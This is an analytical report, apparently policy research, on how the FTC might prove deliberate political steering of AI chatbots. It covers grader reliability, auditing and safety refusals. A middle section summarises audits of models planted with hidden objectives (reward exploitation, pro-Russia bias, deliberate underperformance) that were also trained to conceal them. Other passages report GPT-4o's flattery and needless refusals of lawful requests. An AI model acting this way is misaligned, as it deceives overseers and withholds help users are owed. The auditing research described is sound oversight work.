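Testers increasingly use AI models to grade answers, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. Osman and colleagues checked their AI grader against human judgement and found that it was correct on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three AI graders had a correlation of 0.626 with the average from three people. The AI scores therefore account for about 39% (0.626 squared) of the variation in the human scores. This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked the condition in which their AI graders agreed least.

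Anthropic reports that GPT-5 agreed with its Claude grader on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85 percent agreement among people in a similar exercise. High agreement is less impressive when most pairs pass, because two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed, in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex.

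Changing the grader can change how models rank. Phan and colleagues had four models grade the same answers, and report that the ranking stayed the same. First place did, going each time to a model they had trained themselves, but lower places changed. When the grader was Gemini instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from third to last among six commercial models for consistent framing, and Grok 4.3 rose from last to third.

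AI graders seem more reliable at judging which of two sources is more biased than at judging how biased each one is. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), every AI grader, including Grok, found more bias in xAI's Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. But the graders differed so much in strictness that their overall agreement was only 0.403 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Where is the middle?

Measuring a model's political lean requires a zero point, and graders may put it in the wrong place. Khetan and Khetan checked this by giving their three AI graders an answer written to be balanced. The graders scored it +15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models tested scored between about +25 and +39. Subtracting 15.5 reduces their leftward lean to roughly 9 to 23 points. It also moves Grok's score from −7.8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to about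 −23.

This correction is crude, because the "balanced" answer may itself have leaned left. But in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models erred in the same direction when classifying news articles, often labelling neutral ones left-leaning. Khetan and Khetan's three graders agreed closely, so adding more graders of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

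Some researchers use real politics to set the neutral point from which they measure bias. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with parties' actual votes. A Danish team used a candidate quiz from the 2022 general election and found the popular chatbots centrist or left of centre, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). These methods don't rely on an AI grader to judge balance. But researchers must still choose which country's politics to use, since the centre of the Danish parliament is not the centre of the US Congress, and neither is necessarily the position best supported by evidence.

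Much of the field has the same problems as bias tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Just over three-quarters of the benchmarks defined what they measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53 percent offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it claims to measure. The review covered all kinds of benchmarks, but the definition of political bias is clearly contested, as Anthropic itself says. If the FTC brought a case based on a political bias score, the company's lawyers would surely quote the review.

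### Dating a lean

Comparing versions of a model avoids some of these difficulties, because an error in the zero point affects the old and new versions about equally. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots in which only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. Phan and colleagues also found a large difference between two Grok models, with Grok 4.1 Fast scoring 47.4 percent for consistent framing and Grok 4.3 scoring 25.2 percent.

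Such a difference can direct an investigator to the right months and documents, but it needs careful interpretation. A "Fast" model may not be a direct predecessor of the standard one, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored from 18 to 71 percent depending on how the request was worded. Changes in the tester's settings can also look like changes in the model. Grok 4 scored 96 percent when Anthropic ran its even-handedness test, and Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent when Phan and colleagues ran it. The two teams used different graders, so xAI may not be responsible for all of that fall.

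Knowing exactly when a model's answers changed doesn't show why they changed. Someone who had tested ChatGPT every day in April 2025 could have traced its flattery to the 25 April release, but could only have guessed what part the thumbs-up button played.

### Reading a purpose into a pattern

Answers can still be evidence of steering if they show a pattern that steering would produce and accident probably wouldn't. The Decoder infers from such a pattern that someone deliberately intervened in Grok's answers on at least some topics. In the *Post*'s test, Grok often gave only left-leaning arguments, but on trans rights it gave only right-leaning ones, which matched the public position of xAI's founder, Elon Musk.

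A match between Grok's answers and Musk's opinions is a reasonable ground for suspecting steering, but weak proof of it. Musk has expressed opinions on many subjects, so one match among 30 questions could easily be a coincidence. Training on a particular collection of posts or news articles might also produce one. The inference would be stronger if the tester had predicted the topic beforehand and the change had appeared soon after Musk complained about Grok's answers. Even then, the engineers might have believed they were correcting an earlier slant. A tester could tell from the answers which way the model had moved, but not whether its makers thought the change made it more accurate.

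Gab's chatbot, Arya, shows the risk of inferring any aim from a model's answers. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". In the *Post*'s test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. A tester working only from those answers would have guessed the opposite of the company's stated purpose.

A measured lean in a chatbot's answers is enough to disprove a promise that it will behave neutrally, but companies tend to describe their efforts instead. Responding to the *Post*, Anthropic said "We train Claude to treat different political viewpoints equally", and OpenAI said it had built ChatGPT "to be objective by default". Both statements could be true even if the chatbots failed every test in this section.

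## What evidence from inside the model or the company could show purpose?

The last section described three imaginary companies whose models had the same lopsided pattern of refusals. The pattern came from raters who disliked harsh language at the first company, training against harassment at the second, and an executive's order at the third. An investigator who could examine the models and read the companies' files would have a good chance of telling these causes apart, though some of that evidence would be far more useful than the rest.

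### How far one document can move the odds

If an investigator starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that a lean was deliberate, the table of refusals leaves that estimate unchanged, because the table was equally probable whether or not the lean was deliberate.

Then the investigator finds a memo telling graders to reject speeches against immigration, and judges it twenty times likelier to exist if the company wanted the lean:

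1/9 × 20 = 20/9, which is a probability of 20/29, or about 69%

That would satisfy the usual standard in civil cases, "more likely than not". But the result depends heavily on the starting odds. An investigator who started at 1 to 99 would reach only 17 percent with the same memo. A second document that was independent of the memo and five times as likely under deliberate steering as under error would raise 69 percent to 92 percent, but an email that only forwarded the memo would add almost nothing.

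Nobody can measure the figure of twenty, so it rests on judgement, mostly about how often a company with no such aim would write the same thing. Plenty of companies with no view on immigration might tell graders to penalize "hateful" speeches. If a company that was deliberately steering were only twice as likely to give that instruction as one that wasn't, finding it would raise the probability of deliberate steering from 10 percent to 18 percent.

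### Asking the model

A model's own account of its training is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. The model has no record of the meetings at which its makers decided how to train it. What it writes about its training comes from the text it learned from and its prompt, and further training can change that account as it can any other answer. A chatbot that tells a user its maker ordered it to favour one party may be repeating something people wrote online.

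A model's account of its own behaviour can leave out real faults or include false ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that had been given hidden behaviours. Many of the models readily described those behaviours, but they rarely did so after the researchers trained them not to. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have.

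Questioning a model can show what it knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes asking Chinese models questions on politically sensitive subjects, with each question asked ten times. Some answers contained true information that others left out. A model that sometimes describes a forbidden subject correctly and in detail must know about it, so its developer could hardly blame the other answers on a gap in its knowledge. The answers would still not show why the developer trained it to hold back.

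### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers have tested how well auditors can find something that a developer has hidden in a model. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, teams examined a model without knowing that it secretly pursued high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found this objective. They also cite a later experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

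AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the search many times. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is scepticism toward AI regulation that appears only when the user discusses specific legislation. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any was right.

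| Access given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many replies for which a tool supplied the opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many cases of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

Tools that examined a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that used only its outputs, but they sometimes helped a lot. In one model, the agent found the scepticism toward AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using only chat, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. When the agent had that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which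 was a trace of its training examples.

Success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool worked in 86.6 percent of runs on one group of models. On the hardest group, the average across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so today's agents would probably do better. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, researchers do not yet know whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with those that arise naturally.

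Even a perfect score would not show that the agent could tell deliberate steering from error, which is the FTC's question. The agent knew that each model contained a planted behaviour and only had to name it. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that their models also had quirks from before the experiment, so the agent might report a real problem that nobody had planted. This complicated their scoring, but a regulator would face the same problem in every case. An auditor might find that a chatbot favours Russia's interests and have no way to tell from the model whether its developer wanted that or the model had learned it from news articles.

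### Comparing versions and removing parts

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. An investigator with access to these could run the same matched pairs on each one to see when the lean appeared. This test compares checkpoints with each other, so it doesn't need an unaltered model as a baseline.

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, made a rough comparison of models with and without post-training, working from outside the companies. He gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that most leaned left. Five base models, which had only been pretrained, showed no such lean. Post-training therefore seems to cause the lean, but the base models often failed to answer coherently, and Rozado calls their results inconclusive. He also found that fine-tuning on a modest amount of politically slanted text could move a model to a chosen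 part of the political spectrum. The dataset responsible for a lean could therefore be small and easy to overlook.

At all three imaginary companies, the lean would appear during post-training. An investigator could have the engineers repeat that stage with one component missing. The lean would disappear at the first company without the raters' scores on harsh language, at the second without the harassment examples, and at the third without the examples the executive had asked for. These results would be good evidence of cause but no evidence of purpose, since removing the harassment examples would eliminate the second model's lean just as completely as removing the executive's examples would eliminate the third's. The investigator would, however, know which component's records to examine.

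Retraining a large model is expensive, and the result can be ambiguous when causes combine, as OpenAI thought they had to make its GPT-4o update flattering. In a case like that, removing any one cause might stop the flattery. But if either of two files is enough to produce a lean, removing only one will have no effect, and an investigator might wrongly clear it.

### Training data, grading instructions and published rules

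Grading instructions are much stronger evidence of purpose, because they set out which answers people or AI graders should prefer. At the third company, the instructions might require graders to always score a speech against immigration below a refusal. At the second, they would describe harassment and give examples, and at the first, they might not mention immigration. Vague instructions such as "Avoid harmful stereotypes" are less helpful because they could come from any of the three, so the investigator would have to look at the worked examples that graders received with them.

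Training data can reflect the purpose of someone other than the developer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank in Washington, supports FTC action but thinks the draft overlooks this problem. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it argues that governments such as Russia's, China's and Iran's publish material partly to influence what AI models learn and retrieve. State media are free to read, plentiful and widely cited, and FDD found in its own research that they were overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts.

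FDD argues that a regulator is needed because users can't protect themselves. They rely on chatbots for news, health and election information, seldom open the sources, and can't inspect the training data. AI systems may also fail to detect manipulation. In an experiment FDD cites, researchers tampered with a dataset, and the systems reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the tampering in only 6 percent.

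This is a good argument for examining data, but it fits badly with a theory about companies' aims. A state newspaper's articles in a training set may show what a foreign government wanted, but they are weak evidence of the aims of a developer that collected them because they were free. If the developer later noticed the resulting slant and left it alone, the slant would be a known side effect. FDD would avoid the issue by treating undisclosed foreign influence as a possible material omission, whatever the company intended. The FTC would then have to decide how much a particular source influenced an answer, which is fairly easy when a chatbot cites a web page and very hard when the source was a small part of the pretraining data.

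A published rule about how a model should behave states an aim directly, unlike a dataset. But the model may not follow the rule. OpenAI's rules discouraged flattery while GPT-4o was flattering people. A company that wants to hide its purpose also won't publish it, so the rules that show steering most plainly tend to come from companies that have admitted to it. An investigator would learn more by comparing the public rules with the private grading instructions. If a company publicly promised to treat political views equally but privately told graders to prefer one side, an innocent explanation would be hard to think of.

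### Test results and internal messages

Test results show what a company knew, so they distinguish the first company, which never ran a matched-pair test, from the other two, assuming the third checked that its engineers had carried out the order. But the second and third companies both knew about the lean and shipped the model anyway, so test results can't distinguish between them.

The staff's response to the test is stronger evidence of purpose. The second company's files would show that engineers loosened the refusals, found that more abuse got through, and reluctantly reversed the change. If the files instead showed that the engineers had a fix that didn't let more abuse through, and that a manager rejected it, an investigator would start to suspect that someone wanted the lean. The options a company rejected are some of the best evidence of what it was trying to achieve, and they rarely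 leave a trace in the model.

Messages are the strongest evidence when they are clear, because the writer can state the reason outright. But they can also be jokes, boasts or the opinions of someone with no influence over the product. The employee's remarks that the FTC relies on in its draft prove little because nobody has connected them to a change in a model.

The strongest case would link several kinds of evidence. For example, an executive asks for fewer speeches against immigration, an engineer rewrites the grading instructions the next day, the lean appears in the following checkpoint, and it disappears when the engineers restore the old instructions. Any one of these events might have an innocent explanation, but the whole sequence would be difficult to explain as an accident and would show whose request had changed the model.

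### Chinese models and a purpose written into law

In China, the public record shows a purpose for steering AI outputs. Article 4 of the country's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or undermines national unity (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The internet regulator counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024. It also audits models' answers to political questions, and after a 2025 campaign it reported that named companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

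Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between about 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Some Chinese answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. On its own, that answer would look like an ordinary hallucination, and it may have been one.

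Pan and Xu tested several innocent explanations. If Chinese training text were responsible, switching to English should have removed most of the difference, but language mattered much less than where the developer was based. If Chinese models were simply less capable, they should have done badly on less sensitive questions too, but the gap there was much smaller. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and it was the only one of them whose tested version predated the measures. Even so, Pan and Xu say they have not shown that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM's academic origins, for example, might also explain why it refused less.

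In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. The Chinese model Kimi, for instance, produced a plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do the same for Chinese cities.

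The refusals also followed a pattern that earlier research on Chinese censorship had predicted. That research found that censors worry more about people organizing than about criticism. Liu and colleagues found that even when a request supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6 percent for expressing an opinion to 53.7 percent for mobilizing others. Confusion was not the reason for the broader refusals. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2 percent of the time. (The fourth refused some of the classification questions.)

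Two of Liu and colleagues' results make it harder to attribute the refusals to Chinese regulation alone. First, naming China had a much smaller effect when they asked in Chinese, although one might expect rules meant for the Chinese public to matter most in that language. Part of the reason is that the models more often evaded the question without refusing, but counting evasions did not remove the difference. Second, four American models, which were not built to satisfy China's regulator, refused 22.9 percent of requests about China and none about a foreign democracy. Something other than a legal order can evidently produce a weaker lean in the same direction. Liu and colleagues conclude that their experiment shows how the models behave but not why. General safety training, the training data or a developer's excessive caution about the rules could each have contributed.

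Individual refusals are even harder to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some of the apparent refusals it counted were responses that claimed no knowledge of the politician. But such a response could itself be a sign of special caution if the model would normally have made something up.

China's rules mainly raise the probability of deliberate steering that an investigator should assume before testing a model. If the investigator knows that the law demands political restrictions, and that officials check for them, that probability should be well above one in ten. The refusal rates then confirm that restrictions of the expected kind exist. The same rates in a model from a country without such a law would be a reason to ask for documents.

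### How the FTC could get the records

The FTC has two main ways to obtain such documents from American companies. In an investigation of possible lawbreaking, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the agency must ask a court to enforce it. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to file reports about their business, even when it is studying an industry and not accusing anyone.

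The agency used the first power against AI companies in October 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each and planned to make top executives testify about their products. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation concerns safety incidents rather than steering, but it shows that the agency is willing to ask for this sort of material, since the demands cover marketing and safeguarding practices as well as records of the incidents.

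A Section 6(b) study seems the better first step for investigating steering. Sayyed suggests using one to find out what companies tell consumers, what consumers expect and whether the steering the FTC describes happens at all. The answers would also give the agency a more realistic starting estimate than an invented figure like one in ten. If it learned that many companies' grading instructions contained similar language about harmful stereotypes, it would know that finding such language at one company is weak evidence of steering.

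Existing files would be simpler for the FTC to request than new experiments. It could ask for checkpoints, grading instructions and test results, along with the history of changes to each, though lawyers' advice about a design decision would usually be privileged. It is less clear that the FTC could make a company retrain a model without one component.

### Would companies stop writing things down?

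A company that knows its files could be used to prove a hidden purpose has a reason to keep fewer of them and to avoid testing. The second imaginary company's test left a record of what it knew, while the first company can truthfully say it didn't know. A law that treats the first company better may discourage the tests that would let developers find and correct a slant.

Searches are less useful to investigators when companies are more careful. If a search would turn up a damning memo at 40 percent of companies that steered deliberately and at 2 percent of the others, finding one would raise a 10 percent suspicion to 69 percent, as before, and finding none would lower it to about 6 percent. If companies became more careful, and the search succeeded at only 10 percent of those that steered and 0.5 percent of the others, a memo would be just as convincing, but investigators would find one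 a quarter as often at companies that had steered. Finding none would lower their suspicion only from 10 percent to about 9 percent, which would do almost nothing to clear an innocent company.

Steptoe advises companies to document decisions about steering and to identify the objectives that compete with accuracy. This makes sense for a company that had a respectable reason for steering. The second company's best defence is a dated record of how it tried to remove the lean and what happened. FDD wants the FTC to state in its guidance that keeping records of major data sources supports a company's accuracy claims and counts as evidence of good faith. The agency could treat testing for political slant and acting on the results the same way.

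Some records are also hard to avoid. An executive can give an order orally, but someone has to turn it into grading instructions, training examples or a system prompt before it can affect the model. Engineers normally keep old versions of these so that they can undo mistakes. A careful company could keep the motive out of its files and describe the change as a quality improvement. The investigator would then have to judge the purpose from what the graders were instructed to prefer.

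## Could safety training count as distortion?

Safety training is post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or limit its help with them. Developers announce that they do it, so no internal documents are needed to show that it is deliberate. The Massachusetts Attorney General lists public statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about what they try to stop their models from producing. Safety training moves answers toward an objective that the user may not share, so it is steering in the FTC's sense. The FTC surely doesn't want to prohibit safety training, but it needs a reason for allowing it that doesn't also excuse the conduct it does want to prohibit.

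### What changes in an answer

Developers typically collect risky requests, have people or AI models compare possible replies, and train the model to prefer the safer ones. They also include harmless requests that sound risky, such as asking how to kill a computer process, so the model learns to answer them. Because the model learns from examples which requests to refuse, it will sometimes refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

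Safety training does more than produce refusals. If someone asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, a model that has learned the correct figure could reply in several ways.

| Reply | Is anything in it false? | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | No | Yes |
| Gives the figure and advises seeing a doctor | No | Yes |
| Describes the risk and says it is leaving out the figure | No | Yes |
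| Describes the risk and never mentions a figure | No | Perhaps not |
| Says experts disagree about the figure, though they don't | Yes | No |
| Says it doesn't know the figure | Yes | No |
| Gives a figure that is too low, to be safe | Yes | No |

Declining to give a dosage figure doesn't mislead the user, but a model trained to give a figure that is too low creates a false belief, even if its developer only wanted to prevent overdoses. That intention would be no defence, because motive is irrelevant under Section 5.

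Hedging can mislead even when a model says nothing false about medicine. If a model is right 95 percent of the time on medical questions but writes as though it were 70 percent sure, it understates its reliability by 25 points. Hedging can also mislead on legal questions, where a model may tell someone to consult a lawyer about a filing deadline printed in the statute. Users should still expect some hedging. ICLE points out that Google tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice, and that DeepSeek's terms contain a similar warning.

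How much of this the FTC's theory covers depends on the passage. Any reply that leaves out the figure gives a user who wanted it "a worse output". But the FTC also describes outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives", and it would be odd to call a plain refusal distorted. In a passage reprinted in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), the agency says the alleged promise covers both users' stated objectives and "the built-in objectives that users expect in the AI ...". If users expect a chatbot to avoid helping people hurt themselves, a refusal could keep that promise.

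An open refusal seems unlikely to deceive anyone about the answer, since the user knows they didn't get one and can look elsewhere. It could still contradict an advertisement. Someone who paid for "unfiltered answers" and got frequent refusals would have a reasonable complaint, even if every answer the product gave was correct.

### What footnote 40 exempts

The FTC deals with safety limits mainly in footnote 40. It says reasonable consumers would not expect an AI system to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) quotes this sentence in its comment. According to Sayyed, the footnote also exempts limits for cybersecurity, which would presumably include a refusal to write malware.

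The First Amendment protects most speech from government restriction, but not categories such as fraud, true threats and child sexual abuse material. Refusing to generate child sexual abuse material is therefore an easy case. Refusals about weapons are harder, because whether the law protects technical information can depend on whether the speaker intends to help someone commit a crime. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner can send a chatbot identical questions. If the chatbot can't tell them apart and refuses both, it withholds information that the student could lawfully have received.

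Much ordinary safety behaviour seems to fall outside the footnote. OpenAI's published rules, which the ACLU quotes, bar its models from responding with erotica or gore, although much of both is lawful. A chatbot might also decline to write a suicide scene that a novelist could lawfully write, and offer a crisis line instead. A model that refuses to invent a scandal about an election candidate may also be refusing to produce protected speech. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that wants the FTC to withdraw its draft, notes that Ohio's ban on false statements in election campaigns did not survive a First Amendment challenge.

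As ICLE explains, even false statements presumptively receive full First Amendment protection when they are noncommercial. Footnote 40 therefore does not clearly cover a model that refuses a user's request for an article claiming that a vaccine contains microchips, which is a strange result for a policy about accuracy.

A refusal that the footnote doesn't cover is not automatically unlawful. The FTC would still have to prove deception, and it has conceded that consumers often expect AI systems to balance several objectives. But companies have reassurance only for the most extreme content, and they might respond by refusing less. The Washington Legal Foundation expects the opposite, that companies afraid of being accused of ideology will limit their systems to "the blandest of beiges", even for users who want provocative answers.

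The First Amendment is also a poor guide to what consumers expect. It restricts governments, and few people base their expectations of a chatbot on it. Most parents would probably expect a chatbot not to encourage a teenager to commit suicide, whether or not a court would treat its output as protected speech.

### Are safety and equity different kinds of objective?

Sayyed argues that the exemptions in footnote 40 can't be derived from the FTC's own theory. Suppose one user asks for information and receives an undisclosed safety refusal, while another receives an answer shaped by an undisclosed aim of promoting equity. In both cases, the developer trained the model to pursue something other than what the user wanted, and Sayyed says the safety refusal diverts the user "in the same formal sense" as the equity aim. The test of what a reasonable consumer would believe doesn't depend on whether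 an objective is progressive, conservative or protective. So either both practices require disclosure or neither does, unless evidence shows that consumers expect one and not the other.

ACT sees a clear line between legitimate choices such as safety filtering and covert steering toward objectives that a reasonable consumer would not expect. This line mostly restates the distinction, because it assumes that consumers expect safety filtering. ACT also asks the FTC to protect developers who disclose their filters prominently, at or near the point of use, which leaves the status of undisclosed filters unclear.

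The best reply to Sayyed uses the exception he allows. Consumers probably do expect safety limits, because companies publicize them and anyone who uses a chatbot for long is likely to meet a refusal. ZwillGen opposes the draft but assumes that consumers expect models to keep withholding dangerous or criminal information. It is much less obvious that someone asking a factual question expects the developer to have adjusted the answer for the sake of equity. Footnote 40 is worded as a claim about expectations, so the FTC has at least the outline of this reply, but it hasn't supplied the evidence.

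Many of these cases also differ in visibility, since an open refusal reveals that something is missing and a silently altered answer does not. But this distinction gives safety no special status, because a figure silently left out of a medical answer is as hard to detect as an inconvenient finding silently left out of a political one. Sayyed's argument is strong for hidden omissions.

Even the reply about expectations works better for some safety limits than for others. People who expect a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb may be surprised when it won't summarize two candidates' tax plans. The FTC would need to know what people expect of particular kinds of answers, not just whether they believe AI companies care about safety.

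### What evidence would settle it

Sayyed lists consumer testimony, surveys and copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took it to mean, as the usual kinds of evidence. A useful study would show one group a company's real marketing and a second group the same page without the claims about accuracy. Both groups would then predict how the chatbot would handle specific requests, including whether it might leave out information it had in order to prevent harm, and whether it might do so to promote equity. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the advertising from what people already believed.

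If 80 percent expected omissions for safety and 25 percent expected them for equity, the result would support the FTC's distinction. If the figures were 55 and 50 percent, Sayyed would have the better case. Even in the first case, safety omissions could be deceptive, because a practice can be deceptive when it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The 20 percent who did not expect these omissions might be such a minority, unless the FTC could show that their belief was unreasonable. The mismatch must also be material, so the researchers would have to ask whether knowing about the omissions would change which chatbot people chose.

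The ACLU cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 91 percent of UK adults said AI systems should be developed and used in ways that treat people fairly. This is some evidence against the assumption that consumers want safety but not fairness, but it is weak evidence about the FTC's question, because the respondents were British, they said what developers should do rather than what they thought developers were doing, and a person can want fair treatment without wanting altered facts.

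User expectations can also change because of the conduct the FTC is examining. If every chatbot began hedging its medical answers, users would eventually expect it, and a practice that was once misleading would become normal without anyone disclosing it. The FTC would have to decide whether to measure what people believed when they subscribed or what they had learned from months of use.

### Does safety training make a model less accurate?

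The Massachusetts Attorney General says limits on weapons information and child sexual abuse material do not reduce a model's accuracy, but gives no measurements. Whether this claim is right depends partly on how one counts refusals.

Before safety training, a model tested on 1,000 medical questions might answer 850 correctly and 150 wrongly. After training, it might refuse 100 of those questions, including 80 it had answered correctly and 20 it had answered wrongly, and answer the rest as before. It would then give 770 correct answers and 130 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the whole test would fall from 85 to 77 percent, but the share of its answers that are correct would rise from 85 to 85.6 percent. A critic could cite the fall to argue that safety training made the model less accurate, and the company could cite the rise to argue the opposite.

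Real models show a similar trade-off when they decline to answer because they are unsure, as the Artificial Analysis scores for Gemini and Claude illustrate. But those scores do not isolate the effect of safety training. A tester could do that by comparing one model before and after the training, on questions it answered both times. If correct answers among the 900 questions in the example fell from 770 to 750, the training would have made the model's answers less accurate as well as causing refusals.

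Testers measure needless refusals separately because a model can achieve a low rate of harmful answers by refusing almost everything. They use harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Needless refusals can also be uneven. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused some lawful political requests about China but none about a foreign democracy. General safety training is one possible cause.

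Needless refusals are awkward for the FTC because they can fail to fit clearly within either of its two exemptions. Footnote 40 doesn't cover them if the user asked for protected speech. Footnote 46 exempts errors caused by technological limitations, and a model's inability to separate every harmless request from every harmful one is such a limitation. But the developer also chose how cautious the model should be. If it measured the needless refusals and accepted them in order to block more dangerous requests, they are a known side effect. Most users would probably accept some needless refusals for that reason, but this is another claim about expectations that somebody could test.

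### The "historical injustices" example

The FTC's main example of wrongful steering is a hypothetical company that secretly trains its model to slant factual answers, for instance because the developer wants to correct supposed "'historical injustices' in the facts". The example does not involve refusals. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) interprets it as a developer replacing a correct answer with another to suit its own agenda.

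The FTC cites one source for the example, which Sayyed identifies as a Fox News story by Leo Briceno, dated 22 April 2026 and headlined "Anthropic's Moral Compass Architect Suggested AI Overcorrection Could Address Historical Injustices". Sayyed calls the story a secondary account of an employee's remarks and says an agency that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims should hold its own policy to a similar standard.

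Even taken at face value, the headline supports much less than the FTC's example. It concerns something an employee suggested could be done, not something Anthropic did, and it does not mention secrecy or factual questions. "Overcorrection" would more naturally describe how a system treats people, such as by favouring applicants from a group that earlier systems had disadvantaged. Such a policy might be unfair or illegal, but it need not involve any false statement about history. The FTC added the words "in the facts", which turn a remark about overcorrection into an example of falsification.

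Anthropic promises in its advertising to provide information "grounded in evidence." If the company had trained Claude to falsify history, that promise would help the FTC prove deception. But the promise doesn't prove that Claude's outputs are consistent with it. OpenAI had a rule against flattery, and GPT-4o still flattered people.

The example also covers several kinds of answer that the FTC should distinguish. Suppose a user asks who signed the Declaration of Independence. A model that added women to the list, to make up for their exclusion from politics, would be giving a false answer. If it instead listed the signers correctly and added that many of them owned slaves, the answer would be true, though the user might find the addition irrelevant or political. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) is referring to this second kind when it objects that the FTC never explains how telling a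 customer about slavery would amount to steering.

Other historical questions leave room for disagreement about emphasis. The Washington Legal Foundation contrasts asking who the fortieth US president was with asking why Ronald Reagan won the election. The second question has many plausible answers, including inflation, the Iran hostage crisis and Reagan's charisma, and nobody can say exactly how much weight each deserves. A developer could slant such an answer without stating anything false.

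The FTC's theory is strongest when a developer has trained the model to state something the developer knows to be false. Nobody who asks for the signers expects invented names, and nobody who asks for a safe dose expects a figure the developer has deliberately lowered. Treating both as potentially deceptive would meet Sayyed's demand for neutrality, because the same test would apply whether the developer was pursuing equity or safety. The FTC would still need evidence of what consumers expected in cases of omission, emphasis or hedging.

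## Could a system prompt count as distortion?

A company can make a chatbot understate safe doses by adding a sentence to the system prompt, without retraining the model. The FTC's theory seems to cover this too. PPC Land describes the agency's target as "training or configuring" a model to put an undisclosed objective ahead of accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that a system prompt, by definition, steers outputs toward certain objectives.

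Most system prompts are harmless or useful. ZwillGen lists them among the tools that make models more reliable, and OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight. The FTC would therefore have to examine the instructions in a particular prompt and how they change the model's answers.

### Reading a prompt

A system prompt is the easiest kind of steering to examine. People write it in ordinary language, so a judge can read it without knowing how a model works. Companies usually keep old versions, which show when each line appeared and often who added it. An investigator can also delete a line and ask the model the same questions again, which takes much less work than retraining a model without one component.

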